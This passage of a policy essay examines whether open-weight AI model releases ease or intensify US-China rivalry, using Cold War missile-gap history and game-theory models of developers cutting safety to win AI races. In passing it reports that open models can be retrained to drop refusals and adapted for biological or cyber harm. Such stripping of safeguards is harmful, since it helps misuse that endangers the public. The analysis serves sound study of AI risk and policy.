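# Open Model Releases and Misperception Between AI Rivals

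## What rivals cannot see, and what an open release shows them

Companies in the United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments treat the contest partly as a matter of national security. Laboratories do not tell foreign competitors or militaries how good their best systems are. Some developers nevertheless publish finished models for anyone to download, and the American and Chinese AI action plans both call for open models, according to *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026).

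The effect of open model releases on the rivalry is disputed. One view is that a published model calms a rival, who can test it and stop imagining something worse. The other is that it mainly shows the rival where to catch up and provides some of the means to do so. Both views draw on older research into why states that don't want war still arm against each other.

### Open-weight and closed models

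A current AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. Open-weight models include DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4. Gardels's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* reports an explanation by Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, that the user of a closed model sends it a prompt and sees only the response, not the weights.

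A rival's engineers who download an open model can ask it anything, including questions they would not want a foreign company to find in its logs. They can run the same fixed model again next year and measure how much hardware it needs. They can also retrain it, which matters to a security service because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may help after retraining. In a 2026 article in The Wire China, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper cite findings that people of varying expertise can improve open models on a limited computing budget and adapt them for harmful uses in biology and cyber operations.

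Outsiders cannot tell from the weights alone which data the developer used, how much computing power the training took or how many attempts failed first. They also cannot tell whether the developer is keeping a better model for itself, or what its government intends to do with either model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions". A project can be open to different degrees about its science, code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals and plans. Publishing weights makes a developer much more open about its capabilities but hardly more open about its goals and plans.

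Even on capability, an open release gives a rival only a lower bound. If the published weights solve a hard problem on the rival's own computers, the capability is real, but the developer can easily hold back a stronger model. The lower bound may also rise as engineers learn to get more out of the published model. An analyst who feared that the other side had something much stronger can therefore still fear it after testing the release.

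### Why missing facts make rivals arm

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups without a common authority above them worry about attack, so they gather power, and their neighbours, now less safe, gather power too. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a state, where a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. Some of the fear in this example rests on true beliefs, which limits how much better information can reduce it.

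Ignorance makes matters worse through the worst-case assumption, which means planning as if a rival had the most dangerous capability consistent with what is known. Suppose that photographs show ten closed missile silos but not how many hold missiles. A government that plans for ten missiles makes a worst-case assumption, even if the true number is three, and its neighbour will then start its own count of the weapons built in response. Herz wrote that insecurity compels rivals "to prepare for the worst". Jervis adds that leaders who do not understand the dilemma think money is the only cost of arming, so when in doubt they play it safe and build more. Students of the subject usually cite the missile gap, the Soviet lead that many Americans feared in the late 1950s.

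Misperception is a wrong belief about a rival's capability or intentions, in either direction. According to a review in The Cove, an Australian Army website, Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) examines how decision makers perceive other states, where their errors come from and how they could do better. His 1978 article gives an example from 1949, when American senators questioned Secretary of State Dean Acheson about the treaty that founded NATO. Acheson said that a nation which claimed the treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues. He knew the treaty was defensive and assumed that Moscow knew it too, so he thought a Soviet objection could only be a sign of guilt, not fear.

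Errors of the opposite kind also do damage. In his later essay *War and Misperception*, Jervis argues that both overestimates and underestimates of hostility have led to war. Jack Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) also covers wrong beliefs about capabilities, and lists arms races, pre-emptive strikes, military overconfidence and failure to prepare among the routes to war. A government that overestimates its rival is more likely to enter an arms race, while one that underestimates its rival is more likely to be overconfident.

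*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rivals do not simply tell each other the truth, even though ignorance harms them. Suppose two governments dispute something worth 100 dollars, and war would cost each of them 20. If each is certain it would win, each values war at 100 − 20 = 80, and no division of the 100 gives both sides 80. If they agree that the odds are even, each values war at 50 − 20 = 30, and any division that gives both more than 30 is better than fighting. In general, if one side puts its own chance of winning at *p* and the other puts its own at *r*, a peaceful division exists only if (100*p* − 20) + (100*r* − 20) ≤ 100, or *p* + *r* ≤ 1.4. When the two sides agree on the odds, *p* + *r* = 1. Sharing what each side privately knows would bring their estimates together, and both would gain.

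Yet each side also wants a better deal for itself. Leaders may exaggerate their strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, and they may conceal it where disclosure would expose a weakness or spoil a surprise attack. Fearon shows that mere announcements then carry no information, because if boasting led the other side to demand less, everybody would boast. The head of an AI laboratory who declares her unreleased model a year ahead may be telling the truth or trying to scare off competitors, and nobody outside can tell which. Fearon argues that a credible signal has to be costly, as building weapons or mobilising troops is. Publishing weights passes that test for claims of strength, since no one can fake a working model, but it doesn't guarantee that a laboratory is hiding nothing.

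### The argument that openness calms rivals

No single author seems to have set out the favourable argument from start to finish. In the American debate, as Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes it, one camp worries about Chinese misuse of American models and the other values innovation, transparency and democracy. Neither is concerned with reassuring Beijing. Daniels and Dohmen treat open models as instruments of soft power. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published comes closer, with its complaint that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, but its concern is defence against attackers. The argument has to be assembled from people who each hold a part of it:

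1. *Rivals lack information about each other's AI.* Fearon makes the general point about military strength, and *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, carries it over to states that race towards superhuman AI.
2. *They fill the gap with worst-case assumptions.* This is Herz's view, and Jervis holds it of leaders who misunderstand the dilemma.
3. *Released models supply tested facts.* Loke and Casper say that researchers anywhere can inspect and evaluate open-weight models, with no need for "blind trust" or special arrangements between countries.
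4. *Better estimates lower the pressure to race.* Jervis argues that inspection can ease the security dilemma, because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers. Gardels applies a similar thought to AI: in the late Cold War, he writes, transparency about each other's capabilities was the critical first step towards stable deterrence.

The links between the parts of this argument are weaker than the parts themselves. Loke and Casper want American and Chinese experts to check whether open models comply with shared safety standards, but they do not argue that a government that has checked a model will also fear its maker less. Jervis says inspection helps only when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. A government that wants to win regardless of what its rival does will not slow down because its estimates have improved. Rosato (2026), in *Competition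 Under the Security Dilemma*, would leave even less room for cooperation, since he finds that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete.

A technology race also differs from war. Fearon's two governments have a settlement available that both prefer to fighting, but bad estimates hide it from them. Rival AI developers may have no such settlement, only a vague hope that each will take more care if the other does. Even where a deal exists, neither side may be able to bind itself to keep it. The LessWrong essay puts more weight on this commitment problem than on private information, and downloading a rival's model does nothing to solve it. Lower fear can also be mistaken. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s, too ready to see Germany as an insecure neighbour, took Hitler for a man with limited grievances.

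### The argument that openness feeds the race

The opposing case is easier to find in print, though again in pieces:

1. *A release shows the laggard the target.* Bostrom observes that there can be profit in being the first to know that a technology has become feasible. A developer who publishes a working model gives that knowledge to everyone, along with an exact measure of how far behind they are.
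2. *A release transfers the means.* Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, backed a bill to restrict open releases in order to "keep American AI out of China's hands", as Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* recounts.
3. *A release alarms a leader who thought it was further ahead.* The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which criticises American fear of open models, still calls DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 a strategic shock to policymakers.

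The transfer is also permanent. Ng says governments like open weights partly because no one can take them away, and the same fact should worry a developer who comes to regret a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours managed openness, warns that even well-meant releases can undermine safety where nobody can monitor and respond to misuse.

Bostrom explains how a closer race could discourage work on safety. Suppose a very advanced system needs six more months of work to make it safe after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one whose competitors have the same algorithms may lose its lead by stopping, perhaps to somebody less careful. The same problem arises if safety makes the system slower, and in his example a safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. He allows that openness does less harm in the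 early years, because whatever a developer publishes long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway.

McCaul's worry applies when the leader publishes, but according to Ng, the strongest American models are currently closed and ahead, while China leads in open-weight ones. When the trailing side publishes, the leader gains little new technology and mostly learns how large the gap is. Other countries and smaller firms may still gain a great deal.

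### Two distinctions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two effects of a release as one: capability evidence, which is information about what a rival's system can do, and technology transfer, which is the passing of usable weights, methods or know-how to the rival. Bostrom separated them in 2017, arguing that the benefits of foresight require openness about capabilities and plans but not about technical detail or code. Publishing weights delivers both evidence and technology. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wants only the evidence. In Gardels's article he proposes that each side tell the other before it trains something entirely new, and he says in the same conversation that the proliferation of open models worries him more. The alarm and the visible target cited in the case against openness could also come from a convincing demonstration, without any published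 weights. Bostrom cites a simple model in which more transparency about capabilities worsens a race although it reveals nothing that helps anyone build.

Whether evidence calms or alarms observers depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the leading side's analysts put its lead at eighteen months, and then the trailing side publishes a model whose test results show that the lead is six months at most. Officials who wanted more money and fewer delays now have a new argument. If the analysts had instead feared that the two sides were level, the same results would be good news, but only if they believed the model was close to the best the other side had. The alarming conclusion does not depend on that belief, because a stronger hidden model would make the lead even shorter. An open release can therefore correct an underestimate of the other side by itself, but it can correct an overestimate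 only if there is some further reason to think the developer publishes its best work, such as a long habit of doing so or a business that depends on it.

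## 1955 to 1962: hidden missiles and a visible satellite

American officials both overestimated and underestimated the Soviet Union in the 1950s. They thought it had far more bombers and missiles than it did, and they did not expect it to beat the United States into orbit. Spy photographs corrected the bomber and missile estimates, mostly in secret, while officials learned they had underestimated the Soviet space program when it launched a satellite that the whole world could follow.

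### Open Skies and the bomber gap

President Dwight Eisenhower offered Moscow a way to settle such questions by agreement. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he proposed that the two countries exchange military blueprints and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The American ambassador Bohlen (1955) recorded in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* that when Eisenhower explained this Open Skies plan again that evening, Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, was "100 percent negative". Khrushchev thought the flights would merely let each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had, and he wanted cuts in armaments instead. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime such knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack. He told Marshal Zhukov that during the war he would have paid a great many rubles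 for good photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that such photographs were valuable, but only in wartime.

Their answer points to a real difficulty, because photographs that reassure a government can also guide its bombers to their targets. American analysts wrote in March 1956 that Moscow could get virtually complete target and navigation data on North America from open sources, so under Open Skies the Soviet Union would have given up secrecy and gained little in return. State Department historians see the refusal as continuing the Soviet policy of rejecting international inspections in any form. Moscow also had a weakness to hide, which is one of the reasons Fearon gives for concealment. In October 1956, *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* in Air & Space Forces Magazine described the proposal as a handicap for American negotiators and a bargaining asset for the Russians.

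The Soviet weakness was in bombers. At an air display in 1955, according to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviet Air Force apparently flew the same ten Bison jet bombers around the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least twenty and, allowing for aircraft under repair, assumed there were as many as forty. In March 1956 the American intelligence agencies forecast that by mid-1959 the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, which were slower turboprop bombers, in service. Soviet factories built fewer than 100 Bisons in all, and the Bear force settled at about 100.

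The U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, ended this "bomber gap". CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* describes flights in June and July 1956 that photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. On that evidence the White House refused Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers. This is the clearest case in these years of a government building less because it had better evidence about a rival. The formal forecasts fell more slowly. The president's son John, who worked on the White House staff, compared two of them in his *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In 1957 analysts still expected the Soviets to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, and in 1958 they expected 100 to 200.

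### The missile gap

By then the worry had moved to missiles. In August 1957 Moscow announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead from one continent to another. American analysts could monitor the tests but could not see whether the Soviet Union was building the factories and launch sites to follow. In their 1958 forecast, they judged that it could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly in 1961.

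Khrushchev encouraged such fears. In February 1959 he told the world that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history later declassified, reports that the agency's missile analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. On Fearon's reasoning they should have given the boast no weight, because Khrushchev could have made it just as easily if it were false. But the rocket had flown, and almost nobody from the West could travel in the Soviet Union to check whether it was being mass-produced.

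The agencies counted launchers, the installations that fire missiles. This table compares their forecasts with the numbers that analysts established later in the 1960s.

| Date of forecast | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 | Air Force forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
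| September 1961 | 10–25 (at that date) | 75–125 | 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 | |

Most of these figures come from Parkinson and Potter. The August 1960 row gives the CIA's preferred forecast, and its mid-1961 figure comes from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for a date only sixteen months away.

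Analysts had watched the Soviet Union keep testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. The SS-6 was a good rocket but a poor weapon, because it needed a huge support installation and crews could not keep it fuelled for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy very few and wait for a smaller successor. American analysts had judged the SS-6's thrust and warhead fairly well, but they could not have learned of that decision from data on the missile's performance.

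By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch areas and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the problem, knew from American contractors what a large missile programme involves. Inlow reckoned that the Soviet one would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and the CIA could find no trace of them. The Air Force made the worst-case assumption, answering that the Soviets must have hidden the evidence well. In August it raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 launchers to 700. The Air Force also had money at stake. Bird and Bird, two former CIA analysts, observe in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the worst exaggerations came from the service that stood to gain from a bigger threat, while the Army and Navy estimated low.

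To disprove the missile gap, the doubters needed photographs of every place where launchers might be. The U-2 could not cover enough ground, and Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers, who was on his way to photograph two suspected missile sites. That August the first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that the gap was a hoax. Satellite photographs that summer identified two launch complexes and showed that many other suspected sites were empty.

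On 21 September 1961, an intelligence estimate corrected the count of Soviet launchers able to reach the United States down to between 10 and 25. The State Department has since published the estimate as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) write in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union 4 when Washington learned of its mistake in 1961. The Soviet figure matches the later count of launchers for mid-1961, although officials at the time learned only that the number was probably below 25. The declassified estimates do not count American missiles, so they cannot confirm the 40. An American lead is consistent with Bird and Bird, who say that the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. The comparison leaves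 out the 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles that the September estimate attributed to the Soviet Union, most of them within range of Western Europe.

### Who could see the photographs

Very few people saw this evidence. The CIA kept the U-2 pictures in a secure room and gave clearances to particular posts. Its security office barred the material from the agency's own publications, so many of its analysts worked without it. When the agency lowered its Bison figures in November 1956, those who knew the real reason could not disclose it. Some members of Congress, who did not know that the U-2 existed, suggested that either the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get money or the White House had lowered the new ones to save money.

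The same thing happened over missiles. Senator Stuart Symington, who wanted a larger American programme, wrote in his *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* that the CIA "vastly understates Soviet testing". In January 1960 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, told senators in a secret hearing that Moscow had "a few, say ten" operational ICBMs. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, asked why the basis for the estimate had changed. John Kennedy made the gap an issue in that year's presidential election, although Dulles had briefed him on the differing estimates in July, according to the volunteer-written Military Wiki. According to the same site, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, who had firmly believed in the gap until then, personally examined the Corona photographs in January 1961 and found no launchers.

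The public got the new figures through a leak. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, wrote in The Washington Post that the maximum estimate of Soviet missiles had fallen from about 200 to well under 50. Readers could not check his figures. Two years later Kennedy was still restricting who could read the latest estimate, as the cover note to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) records.

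### Why the build-up went on

The correction did not end the American build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the American force at more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965.

The corrected estimate is part of the explanation, because even an official who fully accepted it still had reason to build. Its drafters lowered the current number but still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, and they thought Moscow could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. The Air Force rejected even the lower current figure and put it at about 50. Penkovskiy had also warned that many missiles would come eventually. The Soviet force did grow, from 4 launchers in mid-1961 to 91 two years later.

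That reason does not explain an American force of a thousand missiles. If the Soviet Union had reached the top of the forecast range in mid-1963 and then added 150 launchers a year, it would have had 125 + 300 = 425 by mid-1965, less than half the American total. Washington also had to consider other Soviet weapons, including bombers and the missiles aimed at its allies, but its existing commitments probably mattered more. Bird and Bird write that after the Soviet successes of 1957 the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Photographs had led the United States to drop the extra B-52s before buying them, but when the same kind of evidence arrived in 1961, these programmes had been running for years.

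American leaders may simply have wanted to be far ahead, as Rosato's view of great powers would predict. The numbers fit that explanation and momentum about equally well. The force might have been larger still without the correction, which Bird and Bird say gave Washington its first sound basis in more than seven years for rationalising defence procurement.

### Sputnik

The Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised American policymakers when it went into orbit on 4 October 1957, while the missile gap was taking shape. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, each country already knew that the other had a satellite programme, but Washington had underestimated Soviet progress. Eisenhower pressed for speed on Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project, only after Sputnik. An American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

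Eisenhower tried to calm the public, saying that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air" and that his apprehensions had not risen by one iota. His popularity still fell sharply, as Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts. The alarm led to new funding for weapons, science and engineering studies, and financial aid for students. From 1964 to 1966, the United States spent more than 4 per cent of its federal budget on NASA. All this happened without any transfer of technology. Sputnik showed the American government that it was behind and that everyone knew it, but taught American engineers nothing about how to build a satellite.

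Sputnik also misled people. The rocket that launched it was a version of the SS-6, the missile that Soviet leaders chose not to deploy in numbers. The launch showed that the Soviet Union had a very powerful rocket, which corrected an underestimate of Soviet engineering. But it also led many Americans to conclude wrongly that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, a large force of these missiles, and it made Khrushchev's later boasts easier to believe.

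### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

In October 1961 the American government publicly corrected the record with a speech by Gilpatric that pointed to American strategic superiority. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* credits the speech with destroying the missile-gap myth, though it dates the speech a year too late. Khrushchev was pressing the West over Berlin at the time, and his threats had relied on an ICBM force that he did not have.

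A year later Soviet medium-range missiles were in Cuba, and some historians see a connection. Khrushchev had hundreds of missiles that could hit Europe but very few that could hit the United States. By moving some of the shorter-range missiles to Cuba, he could threaten American cities without waiting for new ICBMs. He could get some of that effect by bluffing while Washington believed in the missile gap, but not after October 1961. On this argument, exposing Soviet weakness pushed Khrushchev to do something more dangerous than bluffing.

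Others say that Khrushchev acted because he thought Kennedy was weak. Air Force Magazine (2012) calls that belief fundamental to the decision and traces it partly to Kennedy's fumbling of the Bay of Pigs operation, the failed 1961 attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. Jaime Suchlicki of the Cuban Studies Institute, quoted by the advocacy group Center for a Free Cuba (2020), says that failure did more than any other event to encourage Soviet involvement in Cuba.

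These accounts are compatible. The shortage of ICBMs would explain why Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba, and his low opinion of Kennedy would explain why he expected to get away with it. It remains unproven that Gilpatric's speech was decisive. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, and Gilpatric told him only that the Americans knew it too. He may have wanted a base in Cuba anyway. The myth of the missile gap may also be partly to blame, since Marine Corps University holds that it raised tensions and contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe.

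### Four cases in one table

Emery-Xu and colleagues use this history to illustrate a formal model in which states racing for a dangerous technology can trade safety for speed. They sort four cases by whether the rivals could see each other's capabilities and by how far the laggard trailed a capable leader, and they give the risk the laggard accepted in each case.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
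| **Capabilities private** | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: ICBM race |
| **Capabilities public** | High: space race | Low: Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Openness helps when a state can see it is hopelessly behind and gives up (right-hand column), but hurts when a state can see it is close and competes harder (left-hand column). The cases support this sensible idea less well than the table suggests.

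The ICBM race is the hardest case to classify. The United States was ahead, though many Americans believed it was far behind. The Army and Navy expected only about 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected 200. The article also cites a claim that by 1957 the Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959, but in the formal estimate of February 1960 it accepted a figure of 10 for that January. The article suggests that Moscow might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its capabilities. Corona satellites provided much the same information in 1961 without Soviet consent, and the American force still grew from about 40 missiles to over 1,000. Disclosure might have worked better earlier, before the programmes had momentum, but the case doesn't show that it would have. The model also describes a contest to be first with a new technology,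 which is somewhat different from building up a stock of missiles.

The space race fits best, with a public launch, a close second place and a faster American effort. But it is not independent of the missile race, because both entries depend on American reactions to the same rocket in the autumn of 1957, and Washington responded by spending money on missiles as well as satellites. The risk in this cell is also doubtful. The paper concedes that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others, and its example of the dangers is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

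South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. But the leading nuclear powers were the United States and the Soviet Union, and South Africa was not close behind either. It is a small-gap case only when compared with its neighbours, who had no bomb. The secrecy was also imperfect, because the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa.

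The Non-Proliferation Treaty cell has a different weakness. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that most states without nuclear weapons, including capable ones such as Argentina and Brazil, do not race because everyone can see how far behind they are. The treaty also offers such states help with peaceful nuclear technology, and a state that tried to build a bomb would risk severe retaliation, as the article notes. Either the help or the threat could keep a government from building one even if it knew nothing about other countries' arsenals. The article rightly calls the four cases illustrations.

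### Photographs and weights

Enough Corona photographs could show that a suspected site was empty, and by covering most of the likely areas, analysts could set an upper limit on the size of the Soviet force, whereas downloaded weights establish only a minimum for a rival's capabilities. But anyone can examine published weights without a security clearance. A sceptical senator or journalist can ask an independent laboratory to test the model, while no one in Congress could have the U-2 pictures checked independently in 1956.

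The largest difference from an open model release is that the observer gained only information. A photograph of a launch pad may calm or frighten a government, but it doesn't give that government a missile. In all the American episodes of these years, Washington was reacting to evidence of Soviet capabilities, without receiving the technology itself. A rival that speeds up after an open-weight release may be responding to what it has learned or simply using the model. American engineers needed almost four months after Sputnik to put their own satellite into orbit, while a laboratory that downloads a rival's model can be running it the same day.

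## Game-theory models of seeing a rival's progress, 2013 to 2026

Game theorists have modeled races to build a dangerous technology, varying how much each developer can see of its rivals' progress. Seeing that progress doesn't give a developer any of the technology, so the models isolate the effect of evidence about rivals' capabilities. Whether that evidence makes developers more careful depends mainly on how much they would hate to lose and how easily luck can overturn a lead.

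### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that much of the later work starts from. Bostrom cited this simple model in his paper on openness, and a journal version appeared in 2016. Several teams race to build the first true AI, which they all expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

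The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity, which is how much the team loses when a rival wins safely instead. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

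Chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum called μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would want to depart alone, under three assumptions about knowledge:

- In the no-information case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.
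- In the private case, each team knows only its own capability.
- In the public case, every team knows every capability.

The no-information case was the safest. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak cannot tell whether a gamble would help it, so it gambles less. The three researchers thought this case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would work. They concluded that extra information raises the danger and that "we'd be better off not knowing".

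The paper's own curves support a more limited conclusion. Learning one's own capability never lowers the risk. Also learning the rival's capability raises the risk further when enmity is high, but can lower it when enmity and μ are both low. A developer normally knows its own system's capability already, so an open-weight release adds knowledge of the rival's. The useful comparison for the dispute over openness is therefore between the private case, where each developer knows only its own capability, and the public case, where each knows both.

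### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, which makes a tiny lead worth as much as a huge one. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced that rule with a lottery. Their model has two states and runs as follows:

1. Each state has a capability *x* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It stands for things a state cannot change quickly, such as the size of its economy.
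2. Each state chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*.
3. State *i* beats state *j* with probability exp(*m k*ᵢ) / (exp(*m k*ᵢ) + exp(*m k*ⱼ)). This is the logistic formula, and the number *m* in it is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the better performer always wins.
4. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. As in the older model, a state's own success is worth 1, a disaster 0 and the rival's success 1 − η, where η is the enmity.

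State *i*'s expected payoff is therefore *s*ᵢ × (its chance of winning) + (1 − η) × *s*ⱼ × (the rival's chance of winning).

An example shows how decisiveness (*m*) and enmity (η) can tempt a laggard to cut safety. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and the laggard 1.0, and both set their safety at 0.5. The laggard wins 45 per cent of the time at *m* = 1, 23 per cent at *m* = 6 and 2 per cent at *m* = 20. Now let the laggard cut its safety to 0.35. At *m* = 6 and η = 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 23 to 43 per cent and its expected payoff from 0.154 to 0.178. At *m* = 1, with η still 0.9, the same cut barely improves its chances, and its payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.20. At *m* = 6 and η = 0.2, its payoff falls from 0.42 to 0.38, because with so little enmity the laggard gets most of what it wants from a rival's safe success.

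When two states are exactly level and can see it, each chooses safety *s* = 2/(*m*η) in equilibrium, or full safety if that number exceeds 1. A small cut ε in safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*ε/4. Each extra win is worth η*s*, because the state's own success, worth *s*, replaces a rival's success worth (1 − η)*s*. The cut also lowers the state's payoff by ε in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *m*η*s*/4 equals 1/2, which gives the formula. With η = 0.9, level rivals choose full safety until *m* reaches about 2.2. Their safety then falls to 0.37 at *m* = 6 and 0.11 at *m* = 20. There is no such formula for unequal rivals who can see each other, and Emery-Xu and his co-authors computed those answers numerically.

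They proved that nonzero risk always rises with decisiveness in the no-information and private cases. The result for the public case is weaker: risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one decided by a coin toss, but in their simulations it declines slightly once *m* passes 20. They also confirmed that the no-information case is at least as safe as the private one.

Whether the private or the public race is more dangerous depends on *m*. In the main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the private race is more dangerous below *m* = 6 and the public race is more dangerous above it. This qualifies the 2013 finding, which came from a model with no luck. When luck matters a good deal, two states take more care if they can see each other's progress.

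In a public race, the danger comes from near-ties, when both states see that a little less safety would decide the outcome, while in a private race it comes from a state that knows it is weak, doesn't know how weak its rival is, and gambles. Luck removes most of the incentive to cut corners in a near-tie, so safety recovers quickly in the public race as *m* falls. Weak states in a private race change their behaviour more slowly.

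Nobody has measured *m* for AI. The article's rule of thumb is that decisiveness is low early on or in a new field, when no one knows which approach will work, and high in the final stages or when a technology iterates on an existing one. Its best historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain, and spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944. The Trinity test went ahead although Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour public knowledge of capabilities early in a race and private knowledge near the end. That advice is hard to apply to open models, because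 the same release may seem early in the race to someone who expects many more breakthroughs and late to someone who expects current methods to be enough.

### Working out the most decisive race

As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the 2013 model with two teams. Every answer then has an exact formula, so readers can check which case is more dangerous.

In the public case, the leader is ahead by a gap Δ, and the laggard can overtake only by setting its safety below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. The laggard gets at most *s* − Δ if it wins that way and (1 − η)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile when *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − η)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/η. The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, which is the smaller of Δ/η and 1.

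In the private case a state knows its own *x* but not the gap. More capable states end up with higher performance, so its chance of winning is *x*/μ, the chance that its rival is less capable. Cutting safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by ε*x*/μ, but it also lets the state beat rivals slightly more capable than itself. This raises its chance of winning by ε/(μ(1 − *s*′)), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, and each extra win is worth η*s*. The loss equals the gain when η*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′), which gives *s* = *x*/(η + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A strong state is careful whoever its rival is, because its lead is probably large enough.

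The chance of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* over all the races that could occur. For two capabilities picked at random between 0 and μ, a gap of Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ². Only gaps smaller than η are dangerous, so integrating (1 − Δ/η) × 2(μ − Δ)/μ² from 0 to η gives

public risk = η/μ − η²/(3μ²).

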